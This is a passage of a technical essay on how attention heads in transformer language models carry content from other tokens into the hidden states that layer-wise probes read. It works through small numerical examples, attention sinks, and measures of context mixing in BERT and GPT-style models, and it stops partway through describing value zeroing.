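# Attention heads as channels for irrelevant information in layer-wise probing

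## Hidden states, probes and what a probe result is taken to show

Layer-wise probing tests what a neural network represents at each layer. A researcher runs text through a trained language model, records the vectors each layer produces, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on them. The probe predicts a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If it does well on sentences that were not in its training data, the vectors carry the property in some form. The results can be plotted as a curve of probe accuracy against depth, and many papers treat the depth at which the curve rises as the place where the model works out the property.

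Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, complicate that reading. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word, but its attention heads copy content between these vectors from the first layer on. A probe on one word's vector can therefore succeed because of content from another word, and some of that content may be irrelevant to the question the researcher meant to ask.

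### Hidden states as running sums

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding depends on the token alone, so "questioned" starts from the same embedding in every sentence (some models also add a vector for the token's position). The model then passes all the embeddings through a stack of layers. The lower layers are the ones nearest the input, which the model computes first. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the probing literature studies, has 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. GPT-3 has 96.

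The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is the hidden state of that position at that layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to it. Writing h(i, l) for the hidden state of position i after layer l:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

The term a(i, l) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads at position i, a weighted sum of content from the positions to which i may attend. The term f(i, l) is the output of a feed-forward network, whose only input is the state of position i itself. Starting from the embedding e(i) and applying the rule l times gives

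h(i, l) = e(i) + a(i, 1) + f(i, 1) + … + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

A hidden state is thus a running sum, and only the attention terms *a* bring in information from other positions. The feed-forward terms can then transform that information. At layer 0, before any head has acted, a probe can use only the token and perhaps its position.

The formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalization. Modern models rescale only the input to each block, which leaves the sum intact. Early transformers rescaled each block's output, so for them the sum holds only up to that rescaling.

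In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream. They avoid the common name "embedding" because they believe the stream often sets aside part of its space for tokens other than the current one, though they report no measurement of this in the paper. They also point out that, because each layer adds to the stream, content persists unless a later layer actively removes it. Something that a head adds at layer 1 may therefore still be in the state when a researcher probes layer 10.

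In a causal model, such as those of the GPT family, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. In a bidirectional model, such as BERT, each position attends to the whole input. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls these two types autoregressive and masked. In the sentence "The lawyers questioned the judge", adapted from a singular version in Klafka and Ettinger's *Spying on your neighbors* (2020), a causal model's state for "questioned" can hold content from "The lawyers" but not from "the judge". In BERT, every state can hold content from every word. Klafka and Ettinger saw this difference in their probing scores. When they probed an early GPT model for properties of a noun, accuracy stayed at chance on every word to the left of that noun.

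### Training a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the usual formal description. A model f turns an input x into an output, and f_l(x) is its internal representation at layer l. A probe g is a second classifier that maps f_l(x) to a property z. To train and test one, the researcher freezes the model's weights, runs labelled examples through it, saves a hidden state for each example, fits g on some of them and reports its accuracy on the rest. Freezing the weights prevents probe training from changing the model's representations to suit the task (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, 2019).

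*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which compares seven small models on a retrieval task, uses a current version of this probing method. For each sample, it takes the hidden state of the query's last token after every layer and standardizes it. It then fits a separate logistic regression for each layer, using 80 percent of the samples for training and 20 percent for testing.

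The choice of position matters a good deal. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) examines models that do arithmetic and probes the "=" sign, because the model must by then have computed everything it needs for the first token of the answer. The embedding of "=" carries no information about the digits, so anything the probe finds there about the sum must have come through attention. The same is true of punctuation in ordinary text. The probes in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from the last-layer state of its closing period. Some researchers pool several positions instead. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) combine the vectors within each of two spans, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and train a small network to predict the relation between the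 spans.

A linear probe computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, plus a constant. A nonlinear probe adds one or two small layers between the hidden state and the scores, so it can extract more information but can also compute more of the answer itself. In the arithmetic study, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 64 units scored above chance on the tens and hundreds digits at layers 1 and 2 of one model. The linear probe did not, and the effect was gone by layer 3. The study concluded that the nonlinear probe was partly solving the addition itself. A probe's score therefore measures usable information, meaning what a given family of probes can extract, and Belinkov stresses that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. Controls such as random labels are meant to separate these influences.

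### Layer-wise curves

Training one probe per layer and plotting the scores against depth goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compared their probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. They worked on image recognition. In ResNet-50, a standard network for that task, the share of held-out images that a linear probe misclassified fell almost without interruption from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block.

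This looks paradoxical, because a network cannot gain information about its input as it goes deeper. If Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then Z has at most as much mutual information with X as Y does, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Alain and Bengio resolved the paradox by distinguishing how much information a layer holds from how easily it can be used. Deeper layers held no more information about the image, but they held it in a form that a linear classifier could use.

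Their inequality covers a layer as a whole, not the single position within a layer that most probes on language models receive. The model computes the state of "questioned" at layer 5 from the layer-4 states of every position that "questioned" may attend to, so the new state can contain information that the old one lacked. A rising curve at one token is therefore not enough to determine whether the layers are putting content into a more convenient form or heads are bringing in content from other positions.

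Published curves take several shapes. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a token's own identity is easiest to decode in the earliest layers and becomes harder with depth. In the retrieval study, accuracy typically peaked at intermediate layers and then declined. A peak is also a crude summary. For part-of-speech tagging, *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found the relevant information more spread out across layers than the position of the peak suggests.

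### Three claims from one score

Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probing scores as evidence of several different things, from the readability of some information to the way the model does its task, often without defining the terms. For a probe on one token at one layer, three claims need separating:

- The position claim: the property can be read at this position.
- The word claim: the model's representation of this word encodes the property as a property of this word.
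- The layer claim: this layer computes the property.

A probe can recover information from one token's hidden state that originally came from another token. In "The lawyers questioned the judge", for example, a probe on the hidden state of "questioned" might recover whether the subject is singular or plural. Klafka and Ettinger ran this experiment on generated five-word sentences, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and the probe succeeded with both BERT and GPT. The verb itself doesn't indicate the subject's number. They used only past-tense verbs, which have the same form after "lawyer" and "lawyers", and they checked that a probe on GloVe vectors, older word vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence, performed at chance on every word except the noun itself. The source token, the one from which the information originally came, is "lawyers".

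The position claim is safe here, and it is the one Klafka and Ettinger make, but the word claim does not follow. The verb "questioned" can have a plural subject but is not itself plural. Having a plural subject is a real property of the verb, and the model might represent it as such, but it might equally hold a loose copy of the noun's number that has no particular connection with the verb. Each training sentence gets the same label under either possibility, so this probe cannot distinguish them. Some evidence favours the second possibility in BERT, where subject number was strongly recoverable from every token of the sentence, including the determiners.

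The layer claim does not follow either, even if a full curve showed accuracy on "questioned" jumping at, say, layer 3. The GloVe check shows that a context-free vector for the noun is enough to predict its number. If the model's own embedding of "lawyers" also encodes the number, which seems likely, no layer has to compute it. A jump at layer 3 would then show where the number reaches the verb.

Some papers slide from a claim about what information a position carries towards a claim about the word at that position. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trained probes to identify which of four sentence patterns a token came from. At layer 1 their accuracy was near chance (25 percent). From layer 2 on, probes on the subject, verb, object and determiner all exceeded 90 percent. The paper infers that the pattern becomes linearly encoded in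 the representation of every major constituent. That is correct as a claim about what can be decoded at each position. But the pattern belongs to the whole sentence, and a determiner such as "the" has no argument structure, so the result shows little about any individual word.

The best-known example of wording that suggests the layer claim comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick, who reported that in BERT part-of-speech tags are "processed earliest", followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. They also warned that observing a pattern does not show how the model uses it, and that failing to observe one does not prove its absence. The claim that a model uses the information is stronger than any of the three claims. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this point by imagining someone who throws block letters into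 a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word in any meaningful sense.

### Leakage, and an objection to the idea

In machine learning, "leakage" usually means that test answers are in the training data. Here it means content from other tokens that affects a probe's score when the claim drawn from that score assumes it does not. Whether content counts as leakage therefore depends on the claim, even when the model, probe and accuracy are the same. For example, the plural number at "questioned" is leakage if the claim is that the verb is marked for number, but not if the claim is that number can be read there.

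An obvious objection is that transformers are meant to use context. A model's representation of "bank" should reflect a nearby mention of a river. Tenney, Xia and colleagues studied this use of context with a probe that could learn about the rest of the sentence only through the vectors in the chosen spans, and they measured the gain over the embeddings alone. With BERT-large, the F1 score (on a scale to 100) rose from 69.0 to 87.0 for labelling constituents and from 56.2 to 82.4 for classifying relations between entities. It would be a mistake to call that gain contamination.

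The objection is right about the model, and it also rules out a careless version of the word claim, one that requires a state to be free of context. Tenney, Das and Pavlick followed the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" through BERT's layers. The probe labelled "toronto" first as a place and later as an organization, the sports team. Being a team is a property of this occurrence of the word, and only context can settle it. The word claim should therefore require that the model has used the context to represent something about the probed word. A probe could also reach the right label if the state merely held a trace of "playoffs" and the probe had learned that "playoffs" goes with teams. The inference would then take place in the probe, and a researcher who credited it to the model would be drawing the wrong conclusion from the score.

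Tenney, Xia and colleagues preferred probing single tokens to probing whole-sentence vectors, partly because with a pooled vector it is hard to tell whether information comes from the span of interest or from elsewhere in the sentence. Probing single tokens avoids pooling by the researcher, but attention heads have already mixed information across tokens, so the problem remains.

The hypothesis that attention heads act as channels for irrelevant information in layer-wise probing has four parts. First, heads move content between token positions. Second, they do so even in the lower layers, where researchers are most inclined to treat a hidden state as a representation of the word alone. Third, some of this content is irrelevant to the question the probe is meant to answer. Fourth, the irrelevant content changes the probe's results by raising its score, lowering it or shifting the layer at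 which it peaks. Any of the four could be false even if the others were true. For example, heads might move a lot of irrelevant content that a linear probe never detects, or move it only in layers where nobody assumes the state represents the word alone. No single study appears to have tested all four parts together, so the evidence for each has to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

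## How an attention head moves content between tokens

A hidden state receives content from other positions only through attention heads. A head can bring a token unrelated content because of how the head computes its output.

### One head, step by step

The heads of a layer run in parallel on the same input. Write x_i for the hidden state with which position i enters the layer. Each head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which are the same for every text and every position. The computation has five steps:

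1. The head multiplies each hidden state by three of the matrices, which gives three short vectors per position: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i.
2. It scores position j for position i by the dot product q_i · k_j, usually divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key.
3. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into weights, a(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m)), where m runs over the positions to which i may attend.
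4. The head sums the values with these weights: r_i = Σ_j a(i, j) v_j.
5. It multiplies r_i by W_O, which gives a vector as long as the hidden state, and the model adds that vector to x_i.

In the small models that Elhage and colleagues took apart, a layer typically had 12 heads with 64 entries per query, key and value, and the hidden state had 12 × 64 = 768 entries. With all the heads of a layer together, and h now numbering the heads, the update is

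x_i(new) = x_i + Σ_h Σ_j a(h, i, j) · W_O(h) W_V(h) x_j

Code usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to the sum above. Each source token therefore contributes a separate term through each head.

The equation leaves out layer normalization, as the running-sum formula did. The learned matrices can absorb nearly all of that operation. The rest is division by a single number that depends only on x_j, which rescales the term for source j without adding content from any third position.

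### Where a head reads and what it copies

W_Q and W_K appear only in the score, so they determine which tokens a head reads from, while W_V and W_O appear only in the product W_O W_V x_j and determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues illustrate how separate these two roles are with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, save every attention weight, and run it again with those attention weights frozen. If the model has no feed-forward networks, and ignoring layer normalization, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

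The receiving position therefore affects only how much content arrives, which matters for probing. If "questioned" and "judge" both attend to "lawyers" through the same head, they receive the same vector at different strengths, even if it is useful at only one of them. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head in a one-layer model could raise the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" only by also raising that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The content copied from "keep" favours both "mind" and "bay", and the head cannot send one to "in" and the other to "at".

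Copying also compresses the source state. With the sizes above, W_V maps 768 numbers to 64 and W_O maps those 64 back to 768, so the product W_O W_V is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64. Everything the head adds, at any position and for any text, therefore lies in one fixed subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and at least 704 dimensions of the source state do not affect what the head copies. This limit applies to each head separately, and the layer's 12 heads together can write to all 768 dimensions.

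The scores have a similar but separate limit. The matrix that compares two hidden states also has rank at most 64. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) points out that a head therefore cannot use the plain dot product of two full hidden states as its score. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the practice of shrinking each head as the number of heads grows, and proposes making the head size equal to the input length instead.

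A low-rank channel can still carry important information. *Talking Heads* found that two language models write features into low-rank subspaces of the hidden state, and that later layers read them from there. A probe trained on the same hidden state also has access to those subspaces.

### A verb that carries its subject's number

In a simplified example, a causal model reads "The lawyers questioned the judge", and its hidden states have only two coordinates. Coordinate 1 marks verbs, and coordinate 2 gives the number of a noun, +1 for plural and −1 for singular. "The" enters the layer as (0, 0), "questioned" as (1, 0), and "lawyers" as (0, 1). In the singular version of the sentence, "lawyer" enters as (0, −1).

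Suppose that at "questioned" the head's scores are 0 for "The", 1.54 for the noun and 0 for the verb itself. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15. Suppose also that W_O W_V copies coordinate 2 and drops coordinate 1. The head's output is then

0.15 · (0, 0) + 0.70 · (0, ±1) + 0.15 · (0, 0) = (0, ±0.7)

and the new state of "questioned" is (1, 0.7) after "lawyers" and (1, −0.7) after "lawyer". A linear probe that ignores coordinate 1 and answers "plural" whenever coordinate 2 is positive now gets the subject's number right every time. Before this layer, it could only have guessed. Coordinate 1 has not changed, so another probe can still tell that the token is a verb.

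A probe can read the imported content even when the attention weight is small. With a weight of 0.05, the verb's state would be (1, 0.05) or (1, −0.05), and the same probe would still be perfect because nothing else varies in coordinate 2. Content imported with a small weight becomes hard to read only when other content varies along the same direction.

A bidirectional model can show that too. Let the head give 0.7 to the subject and 0.2 to the object, whose number varies independently. Coordinate 2 at the verb then takes four values:

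| Subject | Object | Coordinate 2 at "questioned" |
|---|---|---|
| plural | plural | 0.9 |
| plural | singular | 0.5 |
| singular | plural | −0.5 |
| singular | singular | −0.9 |

The sign still indicates the subject's number. No single cut-off separates the object's number, so the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right, while a nonlinear probe can get all four. The head has brought in all the information about the object's number, but only part of it is usable by a linear probe.

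### Why irrelevant content comes along

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head must give some weight to every position it can attend to. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that in a causal model this weight has to go to earlier tokens or the current one, even when nothing in the context is useful. In the example, "The" got a weight of 0.15 only because its score was 0.

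A head also copies a whole subspace at once. Elhage and colleagues describe heads as "large" in this sense and unwieldy for small tasks. For example, checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person needs about one dimension, but the head has 64. In models slightly bigger than their toy ones, they often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. If a verb receives its subject's gender along with its number, a probe for gender could succeed at the verb even in English, where verbs do not agree in gender.

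A causal model is also trained to predict the next token, so the state at position i has to support a guess about token i + 1, and much of what helps that guess does not describe token i. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads, which read an earlier token and raised the probability that the same token would come next. Some heads seemed to specialize partly in less common words that the tokenizer splits in two when no space precedes them. At the fragment "R", such a head reads an earlier " Ralph" and raises the probability of "alph". A probe on the state of "R" could then recover a name from several sentences back, which is there because it helps the model predict the next token.

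A position can also store content that is used at later positions. Heads at later positions may read the state of "questioned", so the grammatical number of "lawyers" stored there could help the model choose "they" in the next clause. Whether models often use verbs this way is an empirical question, but nothing in training penalizes it. "Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the probe's question, which plays no part in training, so irrelevant information may still be useful to the model.

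### Heads with recognizable patterns

Some attention heads have a reading pattern regular enough to name, and the simplest read a neighbouring token. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the bidirectional encoders of translation models. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. In practice, that position was the token just before or just after. In every such head, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8. A head that reads the token just before is called a previous-token head, and it leaves a strong trace of each token in the state of the next.

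When Voita and colleagues pruned a model's 48 encoder heads step by step, the heads with clear positional or syntactic functions were the last to be removed. Kadem and Zheng's (2026) review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, misreports this result, saying that Voita's team found positional heads to be among the least important.

The syntactic heads come closest to the worked example. For each grammatical relation, Voita and colleagues counted how often a head's largest attention weight fell on the related word, and compared this with always picking the most common relative position. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for going from a verb to its subject was right 77 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the baseline. On the WMT translation data, the figures were 45 and 35 percent. They guess that subtitles require more attention to this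 relation because they have far more first- and second-person subjects.

Their most relevant finding for probing in low layers is a head that tends to give its largest weight to rare words. All four of their models had one, always in the first layer, and it mattered much more to the model's predictions than any other head in that layer. In the subtitle model, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest word of the sentence in 66 percent of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83 percent, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words. Its weights were spread fairly widely, so other words contributed as well. The pattern has no grammatical basis, so any token's state after layer 1 can contain information about the rarest word in the sentence. The models were translation encoders, so the result may not hold for language models such as GPT.

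*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raise the probability of that token. This requires two layers. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of "Ada" into the state of "Lovelace". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" computes a query that matches this copied content, reads from "Lovelace", and makes "Lovelace" the likely next word.

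This mechanism leaves two pieces of content that a probe can find. The state of "Lovelace" holds the identity of the word before it, and the state of the second "Ada" holds a word that followed "Ada" elsewhere. Neither piece describes the token whose state holds it. The model needs the first piece to complete the pattern, because it uses that piece to locate the word to copy. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form early in training in models of every size they examined, except those with only one layer. Their evidence that these heads drive most learning from context in large models is mainly correlational, but the heads copy content whether or not that claim is true.

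### Attention sinks

When an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to the first token and does almost nothing. Many heads behave this way. An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention from many positions regardless of its meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 percent of all attention went to the marker that opens the text.

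A sink helps a head do nothing because the value there is small. If position 0 is the sink and v_0 is close to zero, the weighted sum becomes

r_i ≈ (1 − a(i, 0)) · Σ_(j≠0) b(i, j) v_j

where b(i, j) are the other weights rescaled to sum to one. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form and describes the factor 1 − a(i, 0) as an implicit gate on the head's output. If a sink took 90 percent of the weight in the worked example, "lawyers" would get 0.07 instead of 0.7, and the verb's state would be (1, ±0.07). The import has shrunk tenfold but has not vanished.

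The reverse also holds: a head that does almost nothing while attending to a sink must have a small value there. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if the sink takes at least 1 − ε of the weight and the head's output has length at most δ, then

‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + ε · V_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest value vector. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V_max = 1, the sink's value can be at most about 0.17 long.

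*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens, although its hidden state is unusually large (large enough that it can disrupt probe training). In BERT, the attention sink is often the separator token, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found its values are also near zero. An attention weight alone is therefore a poor measure of how much content moves.

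Barbero and colleagues show a head switching between the two modes in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker the smallest, so the head changes the current token's representation substantially after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

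They also tested how sinks affect the model as a whole. They changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the states of the other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. Collecting hidden states without a marker that the model normally receives can therefore increase the mixing that the probe picks up.

Some attention sinks carry content. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink with similar attention maps in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. In one large model, sinks in the early and middle layers had values less than a fifth of the normal size. Sinks in deeper layers had values of normal size and added nearly the same vector to every patch.

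How much information a probe could get from a broadcast depends on which tokens the sink has attended to. In a causal model, the first token never receives anything from other tokens, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, while every later token can attend to it. If the first token is always the same marker, its state and the vector it sends out are the same for every text, and only the strength varies. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution as a bias shared by all tokens, and finds that it affects performance even though the values are small. A constant bias gives a probe no information about the text, though a varying strength could indicate whether the head attended to other tokens instead. In BERT, the separator can attend to the whole input, so from the second layer on, a broadcast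 from it could carry content from any word.

Some newer designs let a head reduce its output without a sink. Kim and colleagues report that a learned gate after the attention step cuts the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and that Qwen3-Next, a production model, uses such a gate. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a less successful trial of a separate learnable sink. The first token remained the main sink in several heads, and the developers left the learnable sink out of the final model.

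### Sideways into a layer, and onwards

When attention heads carry content "into lower layers", that content comes from other token positions, not from higher layers. Within one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over its input, the model computes every state at layer l from states at layer l − 1, and no later step changes them. For example, a layer-1 head at "questioned" reads the embedding of "lawyers" and adds information from it to the layer-1 state of "questioned".

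Two processes can look like exceptions to the upward flow of information through the layers. During training, error signals pass from the top of the network to the bottom, but they change the weights and carry no content from the text being probed. During generation, the top layer determines which token comes next, and that token then enters at the bottom as new input. A probe on text the model wrote may therefore find traces of what the upper layers computed earlier, even at layer 0, but only through the choice of tokens.

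The direction of flow also limits what heads in low layers can import. A head in layer 1 reads only embeddings and positions, so it can import the identity of other words and whatever their embeddings encode, such as the fact that "lawyers" is plural, but nothing the model has yet to work out from context. A head in layer 6 reads states that five layers have already updated with context, so it may import information the model has computed about a whole phrase.

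All of this carries over to later layers unless something removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads erase content by attending mainly to the current token and writing back roughly the negative of what they read.

A later head can copy inherited content to another token. Suppose that in layer 2 a head at "judge" gives a weight of 0.5 to "questioned" and copies coordinate 2. That coordinate holds ±0.7, so the head adds ±0.35 to the state of "judge". The state now contains the grammatical number of "lawyers", even if no head at "judge" gave "lawyers" much weight. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head. Its attention weights are the product of the two heads' attention-weight matrices, and its copying matrix is the product of their copying matrices.

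The number of chains grows quickly with depth. BERT-base has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. They form 9,504 chains of two heads in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. If content can pass through one head or none at each layer, there are 13^12, or about 23 trillion, paths from the bottom to the top.

Counted by position instead of by head, the routes between two words are far more numerous in a bidirectional model than in a causal one. In a 12-layer causal model, content can get from "lawyers" to the next word, "questioned", in 12 ways, since the single hop can happen at any layer. In a bidirectional model, it can be at any of the five words after each of the first 11 layers, which gives 5^11 routes, or about 49 million.

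Most of these routes carry very little. Barbero and colleagues give an upper bound on how much a small change in one token's input can affect another token's final state. The bound is a constant raised to the power of the number of layers, times the sum, over all routes, of the product of the attention weights along each route. These products shrink quickly, so three hops with a weight of 0.1 each give only 0.001. The actual effect can be smaller than the bound, which also treats the attention weights as fixed although they depend on the input. When Elhage and colleagues removed the contribution of all two-head chains from a two-layer model, its predictions became only slightly worse. They expected such chains to matter more in larger models but did not test this.

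## How much context a hidden state holds at each layer

A transformer has a vast number of routes between two words, but most carry almost nothing, so counting them does not show how much of a hidden state comes from other tokens. The blending of content from several tokens into one hidden state is called context mixing. Researchers have measured it in several ways, with quite different results. The most detailed figures come from BERT, which is an old model, as is GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model discussed below. The results for both show what kind of mixing a transformer can do, but they are not estimates for current models, which are far larger.

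### Attention weights are not enough

Attention weights don't reliably measure how much each word contributes to a head's output. If "questioned" gives 0.7 of a head's weight to "lawyers", "lawyers" may not supply 70 percent of what the head adds. In an attention sink, for example, a large weight on a near-zero value adds almost nothing. More generally, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that infinitely many different sets of attention weights give exactly the same output when the text is long enough.

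For one attention head, let T be the matrix whose row j is the vector the head would copy from token j at full weight. The head's output at a position is that position's row of attention weights multiplied by T. With n tokens, T has n rows, but its rank is at most d, the number of entries in a value vector (64 in BERT). If n is larger than d, the weights can therefore change in at least n − d independent directions without changing the output. The weights must still sum to one, which removes at most one of these directions. Softmax weights are always positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive. For a text of 128 tokens in BERT, at least 63 directions remain.

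If the value vector of one token lies exactly midway between those of two others, taking 0.2 of attention weight from that token and giving 0.1 to each of the other two leaves the head's output unchanged. Different attention maps can therefore produce the same hidden state.

Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the attention weights that does not affect the output. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. The heavy attention to the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappears in effective attention. But effective weights can be negative, so they cannot be read as proportions.

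### Recognizable tokens in mixed states

The same paper has two experiments on the hidden states themselves. One tests whether a state still identifies its own token. The team ran 408 examples (21,723 tokens) from a paraphrase corpus through BERT-base. For each layer, they trained a map from the hidden state at a position to the input embedding at that position. A token counted as identified if its own input embedding was the one in the example nearest to the map's output. They trained on 70 percent of the examples and tested on 15 percent, and never split an example between the two.

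Even without a trained map, hidden states stayed close to their own input embeddings up to layer 4. After that, the share of hidden states matched to the right input token fell steadily. With a linear map and cosine distance, the match was still right 93 percent of the time at the last layer.

This test is easier than naming a word because the only candidates are the tokens of one example, about 53 on average. BERT's input embedding also includes the token's position, so a map can succeed partly by recovering that position. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because an earlier study found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

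They also tested each map on layers it was not trained on. A map trained at layer 1 dropped below 70 percent at layers 11 and 12, while a map trained at layer 12 did even better on lower layers than on its own. How BERT stores a token's identity therefore changes with depth. Maps trained to recover the tokens one, two or three positions away succeeded much less often than maps for the token itself, and their success rate fell with both distance and depth.

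The other experiment measures how much each input token contributes to a state. The method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses derivatives. With e(j) for the input embedding of token j and h(i, l) for the state of position i after layer l, the contribution of j to i is

c(i, j, l) = ‖∂h(i, l)/∂e(j)‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h(i, l)/∂e(k)‖

The numerator is the size of the derivative, or how strongly the state responds to a small change in e(j). The denominator adds up the same quantity for all tokens, so the contributions to one state sum to one. Brunner and colleagues report these values for BERT-base:

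| After layer | Median contribution of the state's own token | States with a larger contribution from some other token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

They conclude that BERT mixes strongly from layer three on, since up to that layer a state's own token is always its largest single contributor. The first row is at least as important for layer-wise probing, because it shows that the other tokens together already account for more than two thirds of the total after one layer. If low layers held nearly pure representations of single words, that figure would be close to zero.

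Most of the context came from nearby tokens. The nearest neighbours contributed most at every depth, and tokens more than ten positions away had their largest influence in the deeper layers. The marker at the start of the input was an exception. BERT's designers trained the model to use this marker to predict whether one sentence follows another, and the marker's hidden state drew mainly on the words around the boundary between the two sentences.

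Two features of the measure increase the share it attributes to context. It adds the sizes of many small influences even where they would cancel out, and its denominator has one term per token, so a longer text tends to lower any single token's share. A contribution of 10.7 percent is still more than five times an equal share among 53 tokens. The measure also reflects sensitivity to small changes, which is not the same as the amount of content a probe could read.

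The two experiments are compatible because a state can keep a readable trace of its own token while being mostly sensitive to other tokens. Similarly, in the worked example, the head added the subject's number to the verb's state without changing the coordinate that marks verbs. A state can therefore hold much more than its token's identity even when a probe identifies the token correctly. The share of context grows with depth while the identities of neighbouring tokens get harder to recover, so the growing share cannot consist mainly of readable copies of those tokens.

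Brunner and colleagues criticized as unjustified the common practice of using classifiers to test hidden states for properties of a word without considering how much of the word those states still contain. They suggested re-examining some earlier conclusions, but did not test whether mixing had distorted any particular probing result.

### Measuring one layer at a time

Hidden Token Attribution covers everything between the input and layer l. Other methods look at a single layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, compare the lengths of two vectors:

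r(i) = ‖context(i)‖ / (‖context(i)‖ + ‖own(i)‖)

Here context(i) is the sum of what the layer's heads bring to position i from other positions, and own(i) is what comes from the position's own previous state, including the part that the running sum carries forward. In the masked language models studied, this ratio was well below 0.5.

That finding undercuts an older method, attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to a later state, and it assumes that attention and the carried-over state always contribute equally. If half of each new state came from other positions, only 0.5^12, or 0.02 percent, of the final state would have stayed at its own position through 12 layers, compared with 0.8^12, or about 7 percent, if the share were a fifth.

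The same arithmetic explains how BERT can mostly preserve its states at each layer and still mix heavily across all its layers. It does not explain the gap at layer 1, where Brunner's team put the context at more than two thirds. Part of that gap may come from how the two measures add contributions. Suppose a position's own contribution has length 1, and 50 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.1 in unrelated directions. Adding the 50 lengths separately gives 5, so context's share is 5/6, or 83 percent. But the vectors themselves largely cancel, and their sum has a length of only about 0.7, so r for the same state is 0.7/1.7, or 41 percent.

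Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object to the ratio on other grounds. Above the first layer, the state that a position carries forward already contains context from earlier layers, so counting all of it as the token's own understates the mixing. Their alternative, value zeroing, removes one source and measures what changes:

1. Run the layer normally and save the output state at position i.
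2. Choose a source position j and set its value vectors to zero in every head of the layer. Leave all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
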